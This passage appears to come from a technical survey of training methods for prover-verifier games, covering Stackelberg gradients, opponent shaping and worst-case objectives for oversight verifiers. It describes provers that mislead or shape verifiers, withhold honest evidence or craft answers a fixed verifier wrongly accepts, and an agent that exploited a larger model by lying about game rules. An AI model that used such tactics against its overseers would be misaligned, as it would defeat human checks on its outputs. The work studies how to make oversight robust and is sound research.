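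The second game was a one-legged hopping robot and an adversary that pushed its foot. Yang and colleagues also tried a cheaper way to make the robot lead, which was to give the adversary ten updates for each of the robot's and leave out the response term. They did this with a different learning method, PPO. The average rewards over 20 seeds were:

| | MADDPG | ST-MADDPG | PPO | PPO, faster adversary |
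| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Trained adversary** | 1,601.6 | 5,113.6 | 473.6 | 521.8 |
| **No disturbance** | 2,436.8 | 5,415.2 | 495.7 | 510.0 |
| **Random pushes of up to 10 newtons** | 1,991.2 | 4,928.3 | 474.3 | 540.1 |

Against the trained adversary, the response term multiplied the robot's reward by about 3.2, though the standard deviation was large, at 3,333. The faster adversary made no statistically significant difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that the response term works better than extra follower updates for a similar amount of computation. But the PPO robots scored only about 500 even when nothing pushed them, so they may have hopped too poorly for the order of play to matter. A fair test would compare both approaches using the same learning method.

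The third game was a fencing match between robot arms. The researchers trained 70 attackers, ten in each of seven settings, and tested them against a hand-written defender. The two best attackers came from settings in which the attacker led. Most attackers in every setting still ended up playing cautiously.

In these three games, the players' rewards are exactly opposed and the response term is 0 at the follower's best response, so the gains must come from training before the follower reaches that point. The corrected gradient is approximately the ordinary gradient against a follower that has already taken one Newton step, which is a jump to the bottom of the parabola that matches the current slope and curvature of the follower's loss. In such games, then, the response term compensates for a slow follower but doesn't change what the leader should ultimately do.

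### When the term matters for worst-case losses

In a prover-verifier game, the response term can also change the destination. Write Hammond and Adam-Day's losses as *c* − *s* for the prover and *c* + *s* for the verifier, where *c* is the worst error on true claims and *s* the worst error on false ones. At a smooth best response the slope of *c* − *s* is 0, so ∇ₚ*c* = ∇ₚ*s* and

∇ₚ*L*ᵛ = ∇ₚ*c* + ∇ₚ*s* = 2∇ₚ*c*

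This is 0 if separate weights control the prover's behaviour on true and false claims, because small changes to the prover's weights at the best response then leave each error unchanged to first order (economists call this the envelope theorem).

With shared weights, it need not be 0. For example, let *v* be the verifier's strictness and *p* the prover's pushiness, both between 0 and 1, with these worst errors:

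*c* = ½*v*² + ½*p*²

*s* = *p*(1 − *v*)

The verifier's strictness *v* and the prover's pushiness *p* both cause the verifier to reject true claims, and pushiness also gets false claims past a lenient verifier. The prover's best response is *p* = 1 − *v*. If the verifier ignores this reaction, the slope of its loss in *v* is *v* − *p*, and training stops at *v* = *p* = 1/2. Counting the reaction adds a response term of −2(1 − *v*), which is negative because a stricter verifier makes the prover less pushy. The total slope is then 4*v* − 3, so training stops at *v* = 3/4.

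If the prover could set its pushiness separately for each kind of claim, it would use 0 on true claims and 1 on false ones, whatever the verifier did. Because the prover would not react to the verifier, both methods would reach *v* = 1.

| | Strictness | Verifier's loss in training | Total error over all provers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Shared weight, no response term** | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
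| **Shared weight, response term** | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.531 |
| **Separate weights, either method** | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The last column measures the verifier against the most helpful prover on true claims and the pushiest prover on false ones. The response term improves the verifier by this measure too, but when the prover has only one setting, the training loss makes the verifier look better than it is. Training against the more flexible prover produces the best verifier and doesn't need the response term.

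A large prover that recognises false claims can probably treat them quite differently from true ones, so the response term may matter less as provers become more capable. A developer can check this by calculating one gradient, ∇ₚ*L*ᵛ, after the prover has finished training. If it is close to 0, the response term is probably small, unless the prover's loss is almost flat in some direction. In that case, a tiny change in the verifier could move the prover a long way.

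### Where the formula gives no answer

If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover's loss doesn't depend on the prover's weights. The loss's Hessian is then 0 and has no inverse, so the response term is undefined. Damping makes the term defined but doesn't help, because ∇ₚ*L*ᵛ is also 0, which makes the term 0. With sampled gradients, damping can do harm, because dividing sampling noise by a small *λ* produces large random steps.

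Yet committing first would help here. Suppose both players have loss −*vp*, where *v* is how much the verifier relies on the messages and *p*, between −1 and 1, is how informative they are. At *v* = *p* = 0, every first derivative is 0 and neither player moves. If the verifier committed to *v* = 0.1, the prover would respond with *p* = 1 and both losses would fall to −0.1. The total gradient can't show this improvement, because the prover's best response jumps at *v* = 0. Pretraining the prover, as Anil and colleagues did, helps to avoid this starting point.

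Large networks cause a milder version of the same difficulty. Their weights can usually change in many directions without affecting the loss, so *H* has no inverse even when the verifier uses the prover's messages. This violates a condition of Fiez and colleagues' theorem, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to the damped update.

Worst-case losses add a further problem. A prover that minimises the largest of several errors often ends up where two of them are equal. Suppose the error is *p* on one true claim and *v* − *p* on another. The prover balances them at *p* = *v*/2, so it moves half as far as the verifier. But each error is linear in *p* and has a second derivative of 0, so the formula fails whichever claim training selects.

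A smooth approximation to the maximum fixes this example. For errors *e*₁ and *e*₂, it is

(1/*β*) log(exp(*βe*₁) + exp(*βe*₂))

which approaches the true maximum as *β* grows. At *p* = *v*/2, the prover's curvature is *β* and the cross derivative is −*β*/2, so the formula gives the correct response of 1/2 for any *β*. The prover's step size has to stay below 2/*β*, however, or its updates will overshoot by more each time. The closer the approximation is to the true maximum, the more slowly the prover has to learn, and the verifier has to learn more slowly still.

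## Opponent shaping: counting the prover's next learning step

The hardest part of the Stackelberg update is the inverse Hessian, which is used to predict where the prover would settle after the verifier changes. Opponent shaping avoids the inverse Hessian by predicting only the prover's next learning step. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version, LOLA, for agents that learn while playing against each other.

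### Looking one step ahead

A prover that follows its own gradient with step size *α* will move next to

*p*′ = *p* − *α*∇ₚ*L*ᵖ(*v*, *p*)

A LOLA verifier minimises *L*ᵛ(*v*, *p*′) instead of *L*ᵛ(*v*, *p*). If the verifier's weights change by d*v*, the prover's slope changes by *C* d*v*, where *C* again contains the cross derivatives of the prover's loss. So *p*′ changes by −*αC* d*v*, and the verifier's gradient becomes

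∇ᵥ*L*ᵛ − *αC*ᵀ∇ₚ*L*ᵛ

The Stackelberg gradient has *H*⁻¹ where this one has *α*, and Hammond and Adam-Day arrive at LOLA by making that substitution.

In the scalar game, *C* = −1 and ∇ₚ*L*ᵛ = *v*, so the verifier's slope is *v* − 1 + *p* + *αv*. The prover rests at *p* = *v*, and the verifier therefore stops at *v* = 1/(2 + *α*):

| *α* | *v* | Verifier's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **0 (simultaneous descent)** | 0.500 | 0.375 |
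| **0.5** | 0.400 | 0.340 |
| **1 (Stackelberg equilibrium)** | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **2** | 0.250 | 0.344 |
| **4** | 0.167 | 0.375 |

A step of size 1 takes the prover exactly to its best response here because the prover's loss has curvature 1. In a direction with curvature *h*, a step of size *α* covers a fraction *αh* of the distance, so no single *α* is right for directions with different curvatures. For example, if a prover's loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another, *α* = 0.1 predicts the full reaction in the first but only a thousandth of it in the second.

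The *α* in the verifier's update is an assumed learning rate for the prover, and *COLA* (2022) points out that the real rate may differ. Using the real rate may help very little. If the prover learns with a step size of 0.001, the verifier stops at *v* = 0.4998, almost where simultaneous descent leaves it. Looking 1,000 such steps ahead would account for 63% of the prover's reaction, but the verifier would have to differentiate through all of them.

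LOLA takes much less compute than the Stackelberg update. For the large prover considered earlier, the extra term takes about as much compute as 2.5 prover gradients instead of 10. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, reject LOLA as impractical because the resources it needs grow with the square of the number of weights. Calculating only the product of *C* with a vector avoids this growth, which comes from writing out all of *C*. The sampling noise in *C* remains, though, and Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games for their sampled version.

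LOLA's main test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Two ordinary gradient learners mostly learned to defect and lost an average of 1.98 each per round. Two LOLA players lost 1.06 each, usually by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. When a LOLA player faced an ordinary learner, the LOLA player lost 1.28 and the ordinary learner lost 1.54.

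### Why LOLA can miss a stable point

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, found that two LOLA players can make things worse for both of them. They imagine a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite directions and pedal with forces *x* and *y*. The riders' losses are

*L*¹ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x*

*L*² = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*

Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but both lose if their forces don't roughly cancel. Simultaneous descent stops wherever *x* + *y* = 1, and the two losses then average 0. A LOLA rider expects the other to ease off in response to its own pedalling, so it pedals harder. When both riders do this with *α* = 0.1, they settle at *x* + *y* = 4/3, where their losses average 4/9. With *α* = 1/4 they never settle, because the LOLA gradient makes both pedal harder by the same amount every round.

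An older method, LookAhead, doesn't have this problem. Each player still predicts its opponent's next step, but treats the prediction as a constant when calculating its own gradient, so the verifier uses ∇ᵥ*L*ᵛ(*v*, *p*′) and ignores the effect of *v* on *p*′. If the prover is at rest, *p*′ equals *p*, so LookAhead stops at the same points as simultaneous descent. It also reduces cycling. In the game where the verifier loses *pv* and the prover loses −*pv*, LookAhead players that start at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium are 0.61 away after 100 rounds, compared with 1.64 under simultaneous descent.

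But LookAhead players don't influence each other's learning, and in the prisoner's dilemma they mostly defect. Letcher and colleagues therefore proposed stable opponent shaping (SOS), which starts from the LookAhead update and adds LOLA's shaping term with a weight between 0 and 1. Two rules set the weight at every step:

- The combined update must never point against the LookAhead update.
- Once the players' gradients are small, the weight can be no larger than their squared length, so shaping fades out near a resting point.

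SOS matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and brought the tandem riders' average loss to 0. Letcher and colleagues also prove that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if the players start close enough to one and the step size is small enough. At a stable fixed point, simultaneous descent leaves the players where they are, and if they are displaced slightly, it does not, to first order, move them further away. The proof requires that the losses can be differentiated three times and that the game's Hessian, which records how every player's slope changes with everyone's weights, has an inverse at that point.

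Hammond and Adam-Day mention this interpolation, SOS, as a remedy for LOLA's failure to converge. But the scalar game's only fixed point is *v* = *p* = 1/2, and Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS with a small step size cannot settle anywhere else. A verifier that is supposed to lead should instead reach the Stackelberg equilibrium, which plain LOLA does with *α* = 1. SOS's convergence guarantee is therefore useful mainly when the desired outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, as an error-free proof system is. The guarantee also requires smooth losses, and worst-case losses are not smooth because their slope jumps whenever a different input becomes the worst one.

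### What later methods change

LOLA's update depends on how the prover's weights represent its strategy. Suppose the prover in the scalar game stores its number as *p* = 2*u* and learns *u*. Its best response is unchanged, but a gradient step in *u* now moves *p* four times as far. With *α* = 0.5, the LOLA verifier stops at 0.25 instead of 0.4. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addresses this by penalising changes in a player's behaviour instead of changes in its weights. When both players use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* addresses this by looking for a pair of updates, each based on a correct prediction of the other.

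*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) treats training itself as a game in which each move is a choice of strategy for the next round. It uses reinforcement learning, rather than derivatives of the opponent's learning, to find moves that lead to high reward after the opponent has updated many times. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), shapers trained against ordinary learners commonly exploit them, while two shapers trained together learn to reciprocate.

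*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reduces shaping to a small change in the policy gradient. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average from the same position. If *A*¹(*t*) and *A*²(*t*) are the two players' advantages at time *t*, player 1 reinforces its action in proportion to

*A*¹(*t*) + *βγA*²(*t*) Σₖ *γ*^(*t*−*k*) *A*¹(*k*)

where the sum covers all earlier times *k*, *γ* discounts the past and *β* sets the strength of the shaping. A player that has done well so far favours actions that help its opponent, and one that has done badly favours actions that hurt it.

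This kind of reciprocity suits the prisoner's dilemma but could make a verifier less accurate. Suppose the verifier gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, the prover gets 1 for acceptance, and *γ* = 1. On a false claim, an honest message from the prover raises the verifier's chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.9, an advantage of 0.4. Accepting the claim would then have an advantage of −0.9 for the verifier and 0.9 for the prover, so the formula gives −0.9 + 0.36*β*. If *β* is above 2.5, training would reward the prover's honesty by making the verifier more likely to accept the false claim.

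### Experiments with language-model agents

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted model-free shaping to a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. The opponent updated its weights after every 20 rounds of play. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five of these episodes, to maximise its total reward over all of them. The average rewards per round after training were:

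| | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they coordinate.

In the first two games, the shaper earned more than it could have by committing to any strategy against an opponent that plays a best response. Such an opponent can always average at least 0 in matching pennies, and can earn at least 1 in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting. The shaper earned more because it had steered a learner into a bad strategy. A verifier trained by shaping might likewise do very well against the prover it trained with, but accept false claims from a newly trained prover.

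Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested their agents against new opponents, much as Anil and colleagues tested their frozen verifiers. In one of their games, two players divide some coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages before proposing a split, so each can lie about its hand.

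Ordinary reinforcement learning produced greedy agents that claimed all the coins and earned 27.5 per round. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6 when playing each other, out of a maximum of about 50. Against the greedy agents, they earned 26.2, slightly less than their opponents' 30.0.

The researchers then froze these agents and trained new ones against them by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the new agents learned to cooperate. When the researchers trained a new agent in the same way against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, the agent learned to exploit the model, sometimes by telling it that scissors beat rock.

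The method was not reliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down after about 400 steps. Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee, which they say is not straightforward to define in games like theirs. In a prover-verifier game, it is easy to define as a bound on the soundness error. But training one kind of opponent against a frozen agent gives only a lower estimate of that error.

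### Provers that follow no known learning rule

None of these experiments trained a prover and a verifier, and shaping fits proof systems poorly. LOLA assumes that the prover will take a gradient step of a known size on a known loss, whereas the soundness error covers every prover, including one that has finished learning or that learned somewhere else. In the scalar game, the LOLA verifier depends on the prover's learning rate, even though the prover's best response doesn't. One can justify the shaping term as a low-compute estimate of the response term during training, but the resulting verifier still needs testing against provers whose training it didn't influence.

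Access to the prover's weights is another difficulty. Foerster and colleagues tried replacing the opponent's real weights with an estimate based on its behaviour. They tested this in a game where two agents collect coins and harm each other by taking the other's colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time with access to the real weights, and about 60% of the time with estimated weights.

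Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove the need for this access in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* by training a network to produce an agent's updates from the agent's own experience and payoffs. The network had the highest average score in a tournament of small games against established shaping methods, some of which could see their opponents' strategies or weights.

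Lee and colleagues acknowledge that maximising reward over a lifetime of learning doesn't by itself make the rule robust to opponents trained against it. They therefore add six rounds in which they freeze the rule, train an exploiter against it, and then train the rule further against a mixture that includes the exploiters. Each exploiter chooses its strategy after seeing the agent's current one, as a follower does. Training against exploiters is much closer to what soundness requires than predicting one gradient step.

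### A verifier that ignores messages

Shaping has no effect on a verifier while it ignores every message. In the game where both players' loss is −*vp*, with *v* the verifier's reliance on the messages and *p* their informativeness, the shaping term is −*αv*, which is 0 at *v* = 0. The Stackelberg term is undefined there. Shaping does help once *v* is slightly positive. At *v* = 0.01 and *p* = 0, the verifier's ordinary slope is 0, but the shaping term makes it −0.01*α*, so the verifier begins to rely on the messages more.

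The point *v* = *p* = 0 is a saddle, and Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS almost surely avoids such points from a random start. Simultaneous descent also escapes this saddle, so the random start matters more here than the shaping. With sampled messages, noise could easily hide a slope as small as −0.01*α*, and pretraining the prover would still be useful.

### When the prover does the shaping

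A prover that takes the verifier's next learning step into account becomes the leader, which in the game of Anil and colleagues encourages it to flood the zone. In the erasure-channel example above, the prover starts to withhold honest evidence on true claims once it takes into account more than about 71% of the verifier's full reaction.

A developer can leave the shaping term out of the prover's update, but the prover may still learn to shape the verifier. In experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, agents learned to shape their opponents through ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward that covered several of the opponent's updates. An ordinary learner given a summary of past play without the longer reward did not learn to shape. A prover is therefore less likely to learn shaping if each of its rewards depends on only one version of the verifier.

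A prover can also shape a verifier whose weights stay fixed. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against many different strategies. The models learned to work out during a game what kind of opponent they faced and adapt to it. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of one of these models learned to extort it, exploiting the model's adaptation to make it cooperate on unfair terms. A language-model verifier that adjusts to the prover over a long conversation may have the same weakness. The soundness error already includes this weakness because it covers provers that plan over many messages, but a test that allows the prover only one message would miss it.

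## Training on the average case

Stackelberg gradients and opponent shaping address the order of play, but they don't make the worst-case loss easier to minimise. The simplest alternative is to minimise the average error over a sample and hope that the worst error falls too. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which it does.

### Two conditions and a short proof

Write *σ* for a prover and verifier together, and *ℓ*(*σ*, *x*) for the probability that the verifier's decision on input *x* is wrong. Let *W*(*σ*) be the largest error on any input and *Ŵ*(*σ*) the largest error on a random sample. Three choices of *σ* matter:

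- *σ*ₐ has the lowest average error on the sample.
- *σ*ₘ has the lowest maximum error on the sample.
- *σ*\* has the lowest maximum error over all inputs.

The first condition is worst-case uniform convergence (Definition 17). For any *ε* and *δ* between 0 and 1, a large enough sample must satisfy

*W*(*σ*) − *Ŵ*(*σ*) ≤ *ε* for every *σ* at once

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. In words, the sample must contain an input that is nearly as bad as the worst one, whichever strategies the networks end up with.

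The second condition is worst-case robustness (Definition 18). With the same probability, and for some slack *ρ* that may depend on the sample,

*Ŵ*(*σ*ₐ) − *Ŵ*(*σ*ₘ) ≤ *ρ* + *ε*

So minimising the average must not make the worst error on the sample much larger than it needs to be.

Proposition 9 states that if both conditions hold and the sample is large enough, then *W*(*σ*ₐ) − *W*(*σ*\*) ≤ *ρ* + *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The proof splits this difference into three:

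[*W*(*σ*ₐ) − *Ŵ*(*σ*ₐ)] + [*Ŵ*(*σ*ₐ) − *Ŵ*(*σ*ₘ)] + [*Ŵ*(*σ*ₘ) − *W*(*σ*\*)]

Choose a sample large enough for both conditions to hold with *ε*/2 and *δ*/2 in place of *ε* and *δ*.

1. The first bracket is at most *ε*/2, by uniform convergence.
2. The second is at most *ρ* + *ε*/2, by robustness.
3. The third is at most 0. On the sample, *σ*ₘ has a maximum no higher than that of *σ*\*, and the maximum of *σ*\* on the sample can't exceed its maximum over all inputs.

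Each of the first two steps fails with probability at most *δ*/2, so both succeed with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

The proposition is useful only when *ρ* is small, because every problem satisfies the second condition with *ρ* = 1. It also treats the prover and verifier as a single learner whose objective is correct verdicts. For it to apply to soundness, *σ* has to stand for the verifier alone, and *ℓ* has to measure the verifier's error against the most misleading prover on false claims and the most helpful one on true claims. The same proof then works if the conditions hold for this harsher loss. If every such error is below 1/2, the worst error on true claims and the worst error on false claims sum to less than 1, so the verifier is part of a valid proof system.

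### A case where the conditions hold

Lemma 19 shows that smooth problems satisfy the first condition. The input space must be closed and bounded, and for every strategy, moving a distance *d* through that space must change the error by at most *Ld*.

If *K* balls of radius *ε*/(2*L*) cover the space and the sample has a point in every ball, then some sampled point lies within *ε*/*L* of the worst input, so its error is within *ε* of the worst.

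A sample of *m* inputs misses a ball of probability *p* with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. If *p* is the probability of the least likely ball, the chance of missing at least one ball is at most *K*(1 − *p*)^*m*. This is no more than *δ* when

*m* ≥ ln(*K*/*δ*) / ln(1/(1 − *p*))

With 1,000 balls, *p* = 0.0001 and *δ* = 0.05, that is 9.90/0.0001, or about 99,000 samples. If all 1,000 balls were equally likely, about 9,900 would be enough, so the number of samples needed depends on how rare the rarest ball is.

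The second condition requires bad errors to be common. Let *φ*(*τ*) be a share of inputs such that, for every strategy, at least this share have errors within *τ* of the worst one. The lemma's slack is then

*ρ* = the minimum over *τ* of (1 − *φ*(*τ*)) · *W*(*σ*ₐ) + *φ*(*τ*) · *τ*

The average error of *σ*ₐ is at least *φ*(*τ*) · (*W*(*σ*ₐ) − *τ*), so *W*(*σ*ₐ) exceeds this average by at most *ρ*. On the sample, the average error of *σ*ₐ is no higher than that of *σ*ₘ, which is no higher than the maximum error of *σ*ₘ. With enough samples, the average error of *σ*ₐ on the sample is close to its overall average error, and the condition follows.

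Suppose the worst-case loss is 0.4. If half the inputs have errors within 0.1 of the worst, the slack is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. If only one input in a thousand has an error that close, the slack is 0.3997. That guarantees almost nothing, because a loss of 0.4 can't exceed the best possible loss by more than 0.4 anyway.

The formula for *ρ* contains the very number that one would like to bound. Rearranging the argument gives a more usable version:

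*W*(*σ*ₐ) ≤ (average error of *σ*ₐ)/*φ*(*τ*) + *τ*

If the average error is 0.01 and half the inputs have a loss within 0.1 of the worst, the worst-case loss is at most 0.12. If only one input in a thousand is that close to the worst, the bound is 10.1, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. In that case, guaranteeing a worst-case loss of at most 0.4 would require an average error of 0.0003 or lower. The bound can't be improved in general, because the lax verifier in the earlier example had an average error of 0.01 but always failed on 1% of inputs.

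Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, note that if some strategy has zero loss on every example, the average and the maximum loss have the same minimisers. Minimising the average then also minimises the worst case, but only if training reaches the minimum, and it usually stops a little short. When each decision is either right or wrong, an average error of 1/*m* on *m* examples means that one decision is wrong, so the worst-case error is still 1. With 10,000 examples, the average must be below 0.0001 to rule this out.

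### Failures that a sample misses

Suppose a verifier fails on one input in a million. A random sample needs ln(20)/0.000001 inputs, or about 3 million, to have a 95% chance of containing at least one such input. A sample of 10,000 would contain none of them 99% of the time. A verifier that judged a billion claims would fail on about 1,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from much smaller samples. For each query, they measure the probability *p* that a language model responds with some unwanted behaviour. For the riskiest queries in a sample, −log *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the sample grows tenfold. They fit this trend to the ten riskiest queries in a small sample and extrapolate to larger ones.

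For a verifier, the queries would be false claims and *p* the probability that the verifier accepts a given claim. Suppose that one false claim in 100 has an acceptance probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Each tenfold increase in rarity then multiplies −log *p* by 2/3, so the forecast is that one false claim in 100,000 has an acceptance probability of at least 13%.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the sample. A developer could use it to forecast that a verifier will fail, but it wouldn't produce the claims the verifier needs to train on.

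The number of balls in Lemma 19 also grows exponentially with the number of features that describe an input. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any feature, the balls have radius 0.025 and are equally likely, and *δ* = 0.05. With one feature, covering the inputs takes 20 balls and about 120 samples. With two features, it takes 400 balls and about 3,600 samples. With ten, it takes 10 trillion balls and about 340 trillion samples.

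The smoothness assumption fails for code. Hammond and Adam-Day put bugs into correct programs for their experiments, with a median change of seven characters. A verifier that accepts everything has an error of 0 on the correct program and 1 on the buggy one, so *L* must be at least 1/7 per character. With *ε* = 0.1, the balls then have a radius of at most 0.35 characters, so each contains a single program, and the lemma would require a sample that includes every possible program.

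A different measure of distance could put correct and buggy programs far apart, but building one would require telling them apart, which is the verifier's job. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, raises a similar concern. Methods for overseeing stronger AI systems depend on small input changes not causing drastic output changes, and researchers may be unable to prove that this holds. The institute proposes experiments with small perturbations instead.

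### When the prover chooses the inputs

All these calculations assume that the inputs come from a fixed distribution. In the programming example the prover writes the programs, so it can produce more of whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

*Odds Law* (2026) models this as a Stackelberg game in which the verifier is fixed and a generator produces answers to maximise its chance of acceptance. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and, on average, 1% of wrong ones. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 90. If the generator finds wrong answers that the verifier accepts 90% of the time, acceptance multiplies the odds by 1 and so carries no information. The verifier still accepts, on average, only 1% of the wrong answers in the original sample.

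A developer could keep training the verifier on the claims it checks in use, so that its training data keeps up with the prover. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* points out that such online training bounds only the average error over time, so individual errors could still occur. An error rate of 0.1% over a million claims allows 1,000 errors, and these could be on the claims that matter most.

### Objectives between the average and the maximum

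Some objectives give bad errors more weight than an average does without ignoring all the other inputs, as a maximum does.

**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average error on the worst share *q* of inputs. One can calculate it without sorting them:

CVaR = the minimum over *u* of *u* + (1/*q*) · E[max(0, *ℓ*(*σ*, *x*) − *u*)]

The best *u* is the error at which the worst share begins. With *q* = 1 the formula gives the average error, and as *q* approaches 0 its value approaches the maximum error. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the equivalent formula for rewards, where the worst share is the responses with the lowest reward.

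**Group distributionally robust optimisation** (group DRO) divides the inputs into groups and minimises the average error in the worst group. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are the groups' average errors, the objective is

max over *λ* of Σ *λ*ᵢ*L*ᵢ

where the weights *λ*ᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. As *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. One group containing everything gives the ordinary average, while one group per input gives the maximum.

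**Reweighting hard examples** can be gradual. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) uses

(1/*t*) log((1/*m*) Σ exp(*t* · *ℓ*(*σ*, *x*)))

which runs from the average at *t* = 0 to the maximum as *t* grows. It is the smooth maximum from the discussion of Stackelberg gradients, with an average in place of the sum. Its gradient weights each example in proportion to exp(*tℓ*).

These objectives score the two verifiers from the five-program example as follows:

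| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Average** | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| **CVaR, worst 60%** | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| **Group DRO (correct and buggy programs)** | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| **Tilted loss, *t* = 5** | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| **Maximum** | 1.00 | 0.40 |

B, the valid one, has a lower loss than A under every objective except the average. But this ranking depends on the settings. If CVaR covered the worst 80% of programs, A would have the lower loss, at 0.29 compared with 0.34 for B.

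The choice of groups matters even more. Treating true and false claims as separate groups fixes the strict-or-lax example, because the lax verifier's error on false claims is 1 however rare they are. It doesn't fix the careful-or-hasty example, where the hasty verifier is wrong only on one rare true claim and one rare false claim. If the common claims are half true and half false, the hasty verifier's average error is 0.02 in each group, compared with 0.4 for the careful verifier. Only groups that isolate the rare claims would reveal the failure, and someone has to know about those claims to define the groups.

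CVaR doesn't require groups, but very rare failures barely affect it. With *q* = 0.01, certain failure on one input in a million adds at most 0.0001 to CVaR.

### What reweighting has achieved

A network can learn a lot from a few rare examples if it is trained to classify them correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler illustrate this with face detection. A network learns what eyes and mouths look like from ordinary pictures, and can then learn from a few watermelons that an oval shape isn't enough to identify a face. Suppose the error on rare images has to be below 1%. A naive estimate is that this takes about 100 rare examples per unit of the network's complexity. But if every wrong rule that fits the ordinary pictures fails on at least 1/8 of the rare ones, about 8 are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

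Their training method draws half its examples at random and the other half according to weights that grow with each example's loss. They tested it on about 274,000 image crops, holding out a tenth. The reweighted network made no training errors after 30 passes through the data, whereas a network trained with ordinary gradient descent still misclassified 0.13% of the training images after 14,000 passes. On the held-out images, the error rate was 0.14% for the reweighted network and 0.35% for the other.

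This is a large gain, but the data were favourable because the researchers had first removed every image that an ordinary network of the same design misclassified, to make sure that an error-free solution existed. Even then, there were failures on about 38 of the held-out images (0.14%), so the worst-case loss on the held-out set was 1.

A similar idea works for language models. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sorted about 14,100 problems into groups by how often the model solved them, and updated the groups during training. An adversary gave more weight to groups with a high average loss. On three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@8, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts, by 9% to 13% relative to standard training. Pass@8 is a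 reasonable measure for a model that generates solutions, but a verifier that is right at least once in eight attempts could still be wrong in most of them.

Low loss on hard training examples doesn't guarantee low loss on new ones either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how a network trained with group DRO can overfit the few examples in a small group. Sagawa and colleagues, who developed the method for neural networks in 2020, countered this with strong regularisation and early stopping. Using correct group labels, they reported much better accuracy on the worst group in unseen data.

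Mislabelled examples are a further problem. If a buggy program passes all its tests and is therefore labelled "correct", a good verifier will reject it and get an error of 1. Minimising the maximum error then trains the verifier to accept the bug. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggest training on a small random subsample, which will probably leave out such outliers but keep many of the rare, valid examples. In their illustration, this works with probability 97% if the rare, valid examples outnumber the outliers by about 4,600 to 1.

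The more an objective focuses on the maximum loss, the less data it uses. In a sample of 10,000, the worst 0.1% is 10 examples. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, address this by fitting a curve to the tail of the losses and minimising the CVaR that the curve implies. At every sample size tested, the networks they trained this way to hedge financial risks behaved similarly in normal conditions to networks trained with ordinary CVaR, and lost less in extreme scenarios.

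Tolerating a small share of failures reduces the amount of data needed. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) studies classifiers facing altered versions of each input, and counts a classifier as wrong on an input only if it fails on more than a chosen share of that input's versions. The paper bounds the number of samples needed, but lowering the tolerated share from 10% to 1% raises the bound about 150-fold when the allowed excess error is 0.1. The tolerance is also dangerous in a proof system, because if 1% of possible messages fool the verifier, a capable prover will look for one and send it.

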